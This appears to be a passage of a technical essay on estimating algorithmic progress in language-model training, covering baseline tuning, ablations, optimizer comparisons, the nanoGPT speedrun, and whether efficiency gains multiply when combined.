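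Some of the improvement since 2014 came from real innovations, including new forms of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so it doesn't memorise its data. A fairer comparison starts from a 2016 LSTM that already had the main innovations and scored 87.7 on WikiText-2. A year later, Melis and colleagues reached 65.9 with a similar size and the same number of layers. At Ho and colleagues' fitted pace of about 10% a year, that is nearly three years of progress, mostly from better settings. The search for those settings took about 1,500 trials in one case, which aren't included in the final model's training compute.

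Poor tuning inflates the historical rate only if tuning improved over time. If researchers had tuned equally badly in 2014 and 2023, the effect would largely cancel out. A badly tuned old method in a recent paper could even lower the estimated rate, because the regression would count it as a recent model. The LSTM results show that the effect can be large over a short period, but not that it lasted the whole decade.

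Comparisons between optimizers, the rules for adjusting parameters during training, have the same weakness. Researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all parameters, unsuitable for Transformers. The newer Adam adapts the step size for each parameter. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each adjustment. With small batches and careful tuning, SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous adjustment, performed about as well as Adam on the same number of tokens. Adam's advantage grew with batch size. SGD with momentum finished slightly ahead of Adam in small-batch runs with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

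Small batches are impractical for large runs because they make poor use of many processors at once. Adam therefore has a real practical advantage, but much of it is in time and hardware use, which a FLOP count doesn't capture. A compute-equivalent gain measured for Adam at one batch size may not hold at another.

The experiments on small models also depend on a well-tuned baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, testing eight values at each of 11 sizes, and checked that a one-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one. They took most other LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues, who had chosen them for much smaller datasets. Removing one of those settings, the recommended dropout, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the scaling law Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute,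 as much as their entire 7.9× gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer.

They corrected this setting but acknowledge that better ones may remain undiscovered, since little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Finding better settings would widen the gap. If they made the LSTM twice as efficient, the 7.9× would fall to about 4×, the gain explained by small-scale experiments would fall to 38×, and the unexplained factor would rise from 290× to 580×. Correcting weak baselines in the historical record would narrow the gap, because it lowers the 22,000×.

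### Whether agreement between methods settles the rate

Anson Ho accepts much of this criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls Whitfill's argument potentially devastating and concedes that growth could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate. He still defends a rate of several-fold a year, partly because he doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all point to rapid progress.

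However, all the pre-training estimates he compares are observational. They use models whose developers chose the compute, and often the same well-known models. If selection biases one estimate upwards, it is likely to bias the others too. The estimates are also so imprecise that agreement is easy. When Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, they found rates from 2× to 400× a year.

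Such direct comparisons don't need an estimate of β, so they avoid the bias in Whitfill's formula. But, as with Grok 3, they tend to start with a model that used a lot of compute for its performance and end with an unusually efficient one. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the least compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. They estimated that the progress common to all developers was only 7.5-fold. The measured rate of progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports halving times for image recognition from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%.

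Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored substantially higher on a knowledge test. This is good evidence of progress. But to convert the higher score into a rate of 2× to 5× a year, Ho needs an estimate of how much compute improves scores, and he takes it from other GPT models, whose methods also differed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year comes closest to answering Whitfill, because it uses Llama families, whose models share a recipe, to measure the benefit of compute. Their regression on compute and date gave 20× a year. If 6× is right, that regression overstated the logarithmic rate by a factor of 1.7, and a negative λ would produce an error in that direction. The evidence is thin, since the families are few and the uncertainty ranges overlap. It suggests that recent progress on benchmarks was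 fast, but it provides little information about loss between 2014 and 2023. Agreement among the methods is therefore weak evidence for 3× a year over that earlier period.

### How much of the gap selection bias could remove

The gap would close if the true halving time were about eighteen months. The regression would then have overstated the yearly rate by a factor of 2.3, much less than ninefold. The table uses Whitfill's simplified model, with training sets growing 2.6-fold a year, to show how strong the selection would have to be to produce this error. Each row assumes a different relationship between data and method quality among laboratories at the same date.

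| Methods of laboratories with ten times the data | True rate ÷ estimated rate | Total gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× better | 1.25 | 270,000× | 3,500× |
| Equally good | 1 | 22,000× | 290× |
| 1.3× worse | 0.8 | 3,000× | 39× |
| 1.5× worse | 0.67 | 790× | 10× |
| 1.9× worse | 0.43 | 76× | None |

These differences are small compared with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies. Selection bias could therefore remove the whole gap, but nobody has measured λ in the data behind the headline rate, and a positive value would widen the gap. The limited evidence tends to suggest that the rate is overstated. A mild overstatement of 1.25 to 1.5 times would shrink the 290× gap by a factor of 7 to 28, leaving 10× to 39×.

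## What ablation experiments on small models find

No single component that Gundlach and colleagues removed from a modern Transformer reduces the training compute needed by as much as 2×. Their small test model trained on about 72 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommends. The text came from C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. A full run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Because an altered network may need a different learning rate, the team tried at least three for each version (0.0032, 0.0056 and 0.01) and extended the search if the middle rate wasn't the best.

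### Gains from individual components

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87× | 0.90 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW | 1.67× | 0.74 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× | 0.53 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× | 0.23 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× | 0.12 |
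| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× | Under 0.07 |

Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network so that they don't grow or shrink out of control from layer to layer. The original Transformer normalized after each layer. Normalizing before each layer gave the largest gain, and it leaves a direct path for information through the whole network. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the numbers, a step that RMSNorm skips.

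Attention on its own ignores token order, so the network needs another way to represent it. Sinusoidal encoding adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector based on the token's position in the passage. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

An activation function is the nonlinear step between a network's weights. Without it, many layers could do no more than one. GeLU lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. SwiGLU multiplies one set of values by another, so that one set controls how much of the other passes through. This requires extra parameters, which the 1.17× figure already accounts for.

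AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, had a negligible advantage over plain Adam. For SGD, the team used the small batches and high momentum that Srećković and colleagues recommend. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate rises and falls during training, hardly mattered.

The five larger gains multiply to about 5.7×, or two and a half doublings, although the components achieve less than that in combination.

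### Mixture of experts and tokenizers

Gundlach's team took their figures for mixture of experts and tokenizers from published work because both are hard to test in small models. A mixture of experts needs a router that chooses sub-networks for each token and spreads the work evenly among them, which is difficult to get right at this size. One earlier comparison, on image models, found a saving of slightly less than 2× from mixture of experts, and another found a substantially smaller saving. A third reported a larger one but didn't match the compute of the two designs. The team used 2× as an upper bound, though some estimates from much larger models are several times higher.

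Tokenizer gains are hard to measure because a new tokenizer changes the tokens that the model has to predict, so loss per token is no longer a fair comparison. The 68% figure behind the tokenizer factor comes from Ali and colleagues (2024), and Byrnes considers it unrealistically high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he instead cites a difference of up to 15% in compression, which would save at most about 1.2× in compute. Using 1.2× would lower the small-scale account from 76× to about 57×.

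However, Byrnes's comparison starts in 2019, and early language models often used whole words or single characters as tokens. A vocabulary of whole words can't cover every word, and single characters split a passage into many more tokens. Modern tokenizers avoid both problems by splitting rare words into common fragments. Switching to them may have produced a gain of more than 1.2×, but few standardized comparisons exist.

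### Tests on somewhat larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested some of the same components on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and noted when it first matched the baseline's final loss. A version that did so after 25,000 steps had a gain of 2×. If a version never matched that loss, they compared how many steps it and the baseline took to reach the version's best loss.

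| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention but moves data through the chip's memory more efficiently. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of attention's intermediate results, mainly to speed up text generation after training. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens.

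The gains for LayerNorm and rotary encoding are similar to those in the smaller ablations. Gundlach's team found a gain of 1.44× for rotary encoding, which falls between the two values here. Both groups' results are above the 10 to 30% that developers of open models reported in 2021.

Sanderson's team describe LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as "compute-independent", yet the combined gain from the three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The final losses suggest the opposite trend, since the three changes together lowered the smaller model's loss by 0.14 nats from its baseline and the larger model's by 0.26.

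Two of the gains for the larger model also conflict with the team's definition. Sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.418 and the baseline with 3.542. Sparse attention must therefore have matched the baseline's final loss within 50,000 steps, so its gain should be at least 1×, but the reported gain is 0.96×. The figure for multi-query attention has the same problem. These experiments support modest gains for individual components, but they don't establish how the gains change with model size.

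### What a tiny, barely trained model could miss

The ablations were compared at a loss of 5.3, which is very high for a language model and equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 model reached 3.28, equivalent to about 27 tokens, on a different collection of web text. According to Gundlach's study of the replication, training used up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 124 million parameters, that requires up to 7 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the budget of an ablation run.

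At a loss of 5.3, a model has probably learned which tokens are common and which often follow one another, but little about how a sentence depends on an earlier paragraph. A component that mainly helps with long-range patterns would therefore show little benefit.

Many of the test model's parameters may also be outside the layers that the ablations changed. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If the model uses 64 numbers per token, a plausible width for its size, its embedding table takes 3.2 million parameters. The sizes of the team's other models suggest that the model's 3.6 million parameters include this table, which would leave only about a tenth of them in the layers.

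Short passages make it especially hard to measure the effect of position encoding. In a 128-token passage, no two positions are far apart, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on passage length. They also couldn't observe any benefit from methods that make long passages practical. Byrnes considers these methods very important but doesn't know how to quantify their effect.

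The way both teams measured gains may also understate them. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. The better version often reaches the target loss mid-run, before it has fully benefited from the lower learning rate, while the weaker version may reach it only near the end. A fairer test would give the better version a shorter run with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

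Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the papers that first explored these innovations used similarly small models. The ablations are therefore a reasonable check on the original claims, but they don't show how the components behave in a well-trained model.

### Optimizer gains in larger models

Optimizers provide better evidence on whether small-scale gains hold in larger models, because researchers have compared them under controlled conditions at several model sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change lowered the loss appreciably. They then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model, where they tested only the leading optimizers.

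To measure speed-up, they fitted a curve for AdamW's final loss at each model size:

L(D) = a · D^(−b) + c

D is the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are constants for that size. If another optimizer reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speed-up is 1.3×. This comparison uses only finished runs, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls.

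Careful tuning of the AdamW baseline removed much of the advantage that earlier papers had claimed for other optimizers. Many of those papers reported 2× speed-ups over AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than about 1.4× as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The fastest optimizers included Muon, which developers have since used for large models such as Kimi K2. AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, whereas Muon works on whole matrices of parameters and evens out the adjustment's strength across directions. The speed-up from these matrix-based methods shrank from 1.4× at 130 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts a slightly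 higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though no run tested this.

By contrast, at a fixed model size, the advantage of matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of training data, and other matrix-based methods overtook Muon at high ratios of data to parameters. A single figure for an optimizer's gain is therefore incomplete without the model size and the amount of data.

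A concurrent comparison by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and Mars average out noise between batches, which helps most when batches are small.

Muon is too recent to count towards progress up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the older switch from SGD to AdamW by training Transformers of several sizes with each optimizer. They found that loss fell with compute at a similar rate for both, which suggests a roughly constant gain over the range they tested, although the SGD runs were unstable.

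### Many small gains in the nanoGPT speedrun

The ablations tested a few well-known components and could miss progress that consists of many small changes. Such changes are recorded in the nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest from which Gundlach derived his rate of 1.6× a year. Entrants compete to train a model with 124 million active parameters as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on the FineWeb collection of web text, using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original code took 45 minutes in May 2024, according to the record list on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

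By March 2026, record 78 had cut training time to 85.56 seconds, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR was studying how well AI agents can improve the code. In June, Wang (2026) announced that Recursive SI, which uses AI to do AI research, had cut the time further, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If that result is confirmed, training is now about 35 times faster than at the start.

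Most steps were small. The first 77 records reduced the time 31-fold, an average speed-up of about 4.6% per record. That is about the size of the differences between learning-rate schedules in the ablations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 and estimates that most saved two seconds or less. Gains this small are easy to confuse with noise. When METR tested AI agents on the contest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to find improvements that disappeared when the researchers reran the final code.

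The contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months is much faster than any plausible rate for the field, because the contest started with a design similar to GPT-2. In a separate analysis, METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas original to the contest a factor of 1.6. Early entrants were mostly catching up with published research, including rotary encoding. Muon, introduced in the third record, was the only invention among the first 20 records.

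### Fewer operations or faster hardware

Training time can fall because training needs fewer FLOP or because the hardware performs them faster. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the tokens and FLOP used for each record. He estimates that better use of the hardware made training only about 1.1× faster over the contest, and that nearly all the remaining speedup came from fewer FLOP. Since the rules keep the model's size almost constant, most of that reduction must come from training on fewer tokens.

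The list of changes from 2025 is consistent with this. According to the list, engineering changes, such as a newer version of FlashAttention, account for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved, and machine-learning changes account for the rest. Those 9 seconds are about a third of the saving but only about 6% of the training time.

Estimates for the longer period since GPT-2 differ more. Gundlach estimates a total efficiency gain of about 75× from 2019 to 2026, while Whitfill estimates 707×. Both find that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.6 to 1.7× a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years. Most of the gap between their totals must therefore come from hardware use, which contributes about 2 to 3× in Gundlach's estimate and 17 to 26× in Whitfill's.

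Gundlach starts from the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, which was up to $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in a 2024 replication. He attributes 10× of the reduction to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer FLOP, which leaves a little over 2× for better use of the hardware. He warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Whitfill's larger figure holds the hardware fixed and includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention. It may be larger partly because an old program can run very inefficiently on a new chip.

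In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, but saved almost no FLOP. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that achieved between 30% and 55% of theoretical chip speed. The range is narrow partly because larger groups of chips lose more time communicating. The headline estimate from Ho and colleagues is also in FLOP, so faster execution can't explain why the ablations fall short of it.

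Training stability is a more plausible source of the missing progress. Gundlach's team say RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more reliable but save little compute. They also found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. In an ablation, both versions have to reach the target loss, so a method that prevents large runs from failing may appear to have almost no value. Developers might not have been able to train some of the large models in the historical record without such methods. Nobody has converted this benefit into a compute-equivalent gain.

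### How much the missing innovations could add

Some speedrun gains carry over to larger models. Gundlach reports that the contest's code brings similar improvements at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains at the smaller size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the changes are unlikely to scale. Entrants also optimize for one model size, one dataset and one target loss, which favours adjustments that work only in that setting.

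Gundlach uses the speedrun contest to check his team's estimate for 2019 to 2023. Their experiments predict a 2.85× gain over those four years, while the average rate he derives from the speedrun implies 6.77×. He attributes the difference partly to over-optimization and ordinary variation, but also thinks his team probably missed some innovations.

The 6.77× figure assumes steady progress from 2019 to 2026, although some of the gains came from later inventions such as Muon. Even if innovations that the ablations missed accounted for all of the difference, they would add only about 2.4×, or about 1.25 of the eight missing doublings.

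## Whether separate gains multiply when combined

Two innovations combine multiplicatively if a model with both has a gain equal to the product of their separate gains. The combination is sub-multiplicative if the joint gain is smaller than that product, and super-multiplicative if it is larger. Researchers can measure a separate gain by adding one innovation to an old model or, as in most ablations, by removing one from a modern model. The same pair of innovations can be sub-multiplicative under one method and super-multiplicative under the other.

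### Adding a part and removing a part

The table shows two invented cases. In both, an old model needs 12 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a target loss, and developers can improve it with two new parts, A and B.

| | Parts that overlap | Parts that strengthen each other |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with neither part (10^17 FLOP) | 12 | 12 |
| Compute with A only | 6 | 8 |
| Compute with B only | 4 | 6 |
| Compute with both | 3 | 2 |
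| Combined gain | 4× | 6× |
| Product of gains from adding each part to the old model | 2 × 3 = 6× | 1.5 × 2 = 3× |
| Product of gains from removing each part from the modern model | 1.33 × 2 = 2.7× | 3 × 4 = 12× |

Two parts overlap when they solve some of the same problem. Each appears valuable when added to the old model, but removing either one from the modern model does little harm because the other still solves much of that problem. When parts strengthen each other, removing either one also removes the benefit of having both, so multiplying the effects of the two removals counts that benefit twice.

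Let G_A and G_B be the gains from adding each part to the old model, and G the combined gain. Removing A from the modern model then gives a gain of G/G_B, and removing B gives G/G_A. Multiplying all four gives:

(G_A · G_B) × (G/G_B · G/G_A) = G²

If multiplying the gains from adding each change alone understates the combined gain, then multiplying the losses from removing each change from the full system must overstate it by the same factor. This also holds for more than two changes, provided they interact only in pairs.

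A cumulative ablation adds the parts one after another. Its gains always multiply to the total because each step starts where the last one ended. It therefore can't show by itself whether the parts interact. Changing the order changes how much of the gain is credited to each part, but not the total. In the right-hand case above, A's gain is 1.5× if it is added first and 3× if it is added second.

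### The retro and modern Transformers

To test whether their ablation gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that reverts four features of the modern one. It uses GeLU instead of SwiGLU, LayerNorm after each layer instead of RMSNorm before it, sinusoidal instead of rotary position encoding, and an inverse square root learning-rate schedule instead of cosine decay. Both models use AdamW. The table compares the product of the separate gains with two measurements of the combined gain, all at a loss of 5.3.

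| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Combined gain, fitted curves | Combined gain, single training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× | 2.7× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7× | 7.9× | 5.9× |

The second row is not independent evidence of an interaction, because the 21.7× and the 7.9× both include the step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer. The 21.7× is the product of the four separate gains and a gain of about 6× for that step. In each row, the fitted result is lower than the product by a factor of about 2.7, and the whole shortfall comes from the four later changes.

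The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on the method. The team's main figures come from scaling curves fitted to models of many sizes. A footnote gives results from single training curves, which put the combined gain from the four changes at 2.7×. The product of the individual gains is only 1.3 times larger. The single-curve comparison is probably fairer, since the individual ablations also used models of one size. The fitted curves use only results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15, so the 1.33× figure requires extending the curves below the data. Forethought cites the larger discrepancy as a finding that such improvements don't multiply, but doesn't mention the alternative figures.

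The relation between adding and removing changes gives another reason to doubt the 1.33×. If the changes interact only in pairs, the gains from adding them one at a time to the retro Transformer should multiply to 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5×, meaning that the changes would, on balance, make the old model less efficient. This is hard to reconcile with earlier evidence from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), in which Narang, Chung and colleagues added modifications one at a time to a Transformer with 223 million parameters and found that both SwiGLU and RMSNorm improved it. With the single-curve figure of 2.7×, the same calculation gives about 2×, which is much more plausible.

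### Mismatched parts or unequal tuning

Gundlach's team explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might run much worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the modern parts don't suit it. An engineer who made that swap would overestimate how much engines had improved. Similarly, normalization after each layer may work worse in a network with modern components than it did in the original Transformer.

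On this account, modern components strengthen one another, as in the right-hand column of the invented example. The team call the result sub-multiplicative because the combined gain is smaller than the product of the components' ablation gains. The same components would be super-multiplicative if each gain were measured by adding the component to the old model.

The paper cites Adam as evidence that a component's value depends on what it is combined with. Adam improves Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or SGD. The paper's own LSTM uses AdamW with momentum switched off, which makes it behave much like RMSProp.

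Unequal tuning could produce the same pattern. If the ablated models had worse settings than the retro Transformer, each removal would seem to hurt performance more than it does, and the errors would multiply. Overstating each of the four gains by 28% would be enough to turn 1.33× into 3.55×, and overstating each by 7% would be enough to explain the single-curve result.

Each ablated model got at least three learning rates, while the retro Transformer got eight at each of 11 sizes. The wider search may not have found better settings, because its trial runs used only 5% of the recommended training tokens, and the best rate for a short run may not suit a full one. Both searches used the same spacing between rates, and the team extended the ablation search when the best rate was at the edge of the range. The learning rate alone therefore seems unlikely to have made a large difference, though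 neither search covered settings such as the length of the warm-up, when the rate rises to its peak.

The experiments also differed in setup, since the ablations compared models of one size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the scaling experiments used 40 tokens per parameter and compared the best model size at each budget. Changing the model size can partly offset an inefficient design in the scaling comparison, but not in an ablation. This could make the separate gains larger than the combined one even without any mismatch between components.

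A direct test would be to add each modern component to the retro Transformer, with the same tuning as in the removal experiments. If the mismatch account is right, the gains measured by adding components should be clearly smaller than those measured by removing them. If both methods give inflated gains, tuning is the more likely cause.

### The effect on the gap

Interactions of this kind widen the gap. With the 21.7× product, the small-scale account would be about 208×, leaving a gap of about 106×. With the measured 7.9×, the account falls to 76× and the gap grows to 290×. With the single-curve figure of 5.9×, the account is 57× and the gap is nearly 390×.

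These direct comparisons already include any benefit that the tested components give one another, so only interactions involving the untested innovations could still explain the shortfall. Mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers would have to make one another, or the modern Transformer, 290 times more valuable than their separate gains suggest. Little of that increase could come from combining mixture of experts with the Transformer, because the estimated gain from mixture of experts comes largely from comparisons with Transformers that lack the experts, and so already includes much of the benefit of combining the two.

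### Studies that stack modifications

Narang and colleagues' study provides less evidence about combining changes than its size suggests. Their baseline already normalized before each layer and used relative position information, so it included versions of the two most valuable architectural changes in the later ablations. They tested nearly all modifications separately, with fixed hyperparameters, and most brought no meaningful improvement. Several of the successful ones came from the same codebase, which suggests that a modification's value can depend on implementation details as well as on the other components.

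In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also tested whether tuning could fix one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Of the 25 configurations they tried, 23 still underperformed.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) is the most careful test of interactions. It tests five changes: mixture of experts, the Muon optimizer, extra normalization, a gate on the output of attention, and a hybrid design that replaces most attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size memory. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each, with about 51.5 million active parameters and 300 million tokens. The paper reports loss in nats rather than compute gains, but if compute gains multiply, small reductions in loss should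 approximately add up.

The separate gains mostly multiplied when combined. On average, mixture-of-experts lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalization by 0.019. The interactions between them were small. Mixture-of-experts seemed to work better with extra normalization and with Muon, while Muon and the hybrid weakened each other. In the largest interaction, turning on one change altered the other's benefit by about 0.024 nats, which is equivalent to roughly 15% of the compute under the scaling law that Gundlach's team fitted. Closing a 290× gap would take about 40 favourable interactions of that size.

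The attention gate shows how misleading a single comparison can be. Added alone to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, but its average effect across the tested combinations was practically zero. That doesn't mean a gate is useless in general, because Sengupta had narrowed other layers to offset the gate's parameters. Pairwise interactions don't explain the difference between the gate's solo and average effects, since they predict almost no benefit from the gate alone. Three or more changes probably interact, but the experiment can't separate those interactions from simpler effects because it tested only half the combinations.

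Zhao and colleagues found signs that gains overlap in larger models. They tested QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, and selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens. With 1.2 billion parameters, these raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points separately, but by only 0.2 together. With 3 billion, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points separately and 1.2 together. But QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, an activation function similar to SwiGLU, ranked seventh at the smaller size and first at the larger. Most of these results come from single runs, and repeated runs of the smaller baseline varied by about 0.2 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

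*IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) claims the opposite interaction, that changes help more together than separately. Grigorev added four architectural changes separately to a model with 70 million parameters. The reductions in loss sum to 0.047 nats, while all four changes together gave 0.053, which Grigorev interprets as synergy. But a second table in the same report puts the combined reduction at 0.047, exactly the sum. The losses for the same two configurations also differ by about 0.05 between the tables, as much as the entire improvement, so the report is weak evidence for any interaction.

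Gains can also shrink because developers find the easiest improvements first. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes an open competition to build language models that fit into 16 megabytes. Entrants improved the score by 0.10 bits per byte of text in the first five days and by about 0.06 in the next 30. Part of the early progress came from fixing evaluation errors, so the slowdown doesn't show that the later changes overlapped with the earlier ones.

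### Changes that make larger runs possible

Innovations could strengthen one another much more if one makes a training run possible. QK-Norm, for example, limits the size of attention scores, which can keep training stable at higher learning rates. Grigorev's separate tests of the architectural changes all used the same learning rate, so they couldn't measure any benefit from raising it.

Zhao and colleagues found that training stability can change abruptly with model size. HybridNorm, which normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward part of each layer, was one of only two modifications with a clearly significant benefit at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, all three attempts to train with it failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute the failures to normalizing after the feed-forward part, which lets the variation in the network's internal values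 grow with depth. They kept the training recipe fixed, and different settings might have prevented the failures.

If an old method can't complete a training run, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. In practice, developers can often keep an unstable method working with a lower learning rate or smaller batches. The gain from a stability improvement is then the extra compute those workarounds would need. None of these studies measures that extra compute for the large models of the period.

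A stability improvement can raise measured progress, because it changes the loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. Pure speedups don't have this effect. Sanderson and colleagues assign FlashAttention a formal gain of 1×, even though it runs two to four times as fast as standard attention code.

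## Why the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's. If that is right, the 7.9× gain they measured on tiny models is much smaller than the gain at 2023 compute budgets. This is the most direct evidence against Premise 4, the assumption that a gain measured on a small model holds on a large one. However, the experiment used only models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so any estimate of the gain in large models is a long extrapolation.

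### A gain that depends on compute

Suppose that the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) for an old method and B·C^(−b) for a new one, and that both have the same floor. When the two methods reach the same loss:

A · C_old^(−a) = B · C_new^(−b)

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old / C_new. If the two exponents are equal, the gain equals (A/B)^(1/a), which doesn't depend on compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two scaling laws are then parallel lines a constant horizontal distance apart.

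If b is greater than a, the lines move apart, and the gain depends on where one measures it. One option is to fix the old method's compute at C and work out how little the new method needs to match it:

gain₁(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^((b−a)/b)

The other is to fix the new method's compute at C and work out how much the old method would need:

gain₂(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^((b−a)/a)

Both gains grow as a power of C, but the second grows faster because its exponent has the smaller number, a, in the denominator. At any C, the logarithm of the second gain is b/a times the logarithm of the first. The second convention matches the usual definition of effective compute, since C multiplied by the second gain is the compute the old method would need to match the new method at C.

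### The scaling experiment

Gundlach's team trained modern Transformers, retro Transformers and LSTMs on the C4 web text. For each type, they varied the width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and gained one layer for every 16 units of width. The LSTMs had a single layer and about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters.

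For each family, the team found the lowest loss that any model reached at each amount of compute. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because stopping a run too early could have missed the lowest loss at some amount of compute. Running too long does no harm, because a larger model then reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. When they fitted the floor too, it came out close to 1.9 for all three families, and estimates in the studies they cite range from 1.68 to 2.01. Changing the floor within this range affects the results much less than changing the exponents. The assumption that both designs share a floor matters more than its exact value. If the LSTM had a higher floor, no amount of compute would let it match the best Transformers, and the gain would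 grow even faster than a power law.

| Network | Exponent | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how much compute is needed to reduce the loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and 1,700 times as much for the modern Transformer.

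The exponents of the two Transformers are much closer together. According to these fits, the modern Transformer's gain over the retro one grows about 1.9-fold between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget for 2023. Gundlach and colleagues treat that gain as constant. Over the same range, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 240-fold under the second convention.

### The gain at larger budgets

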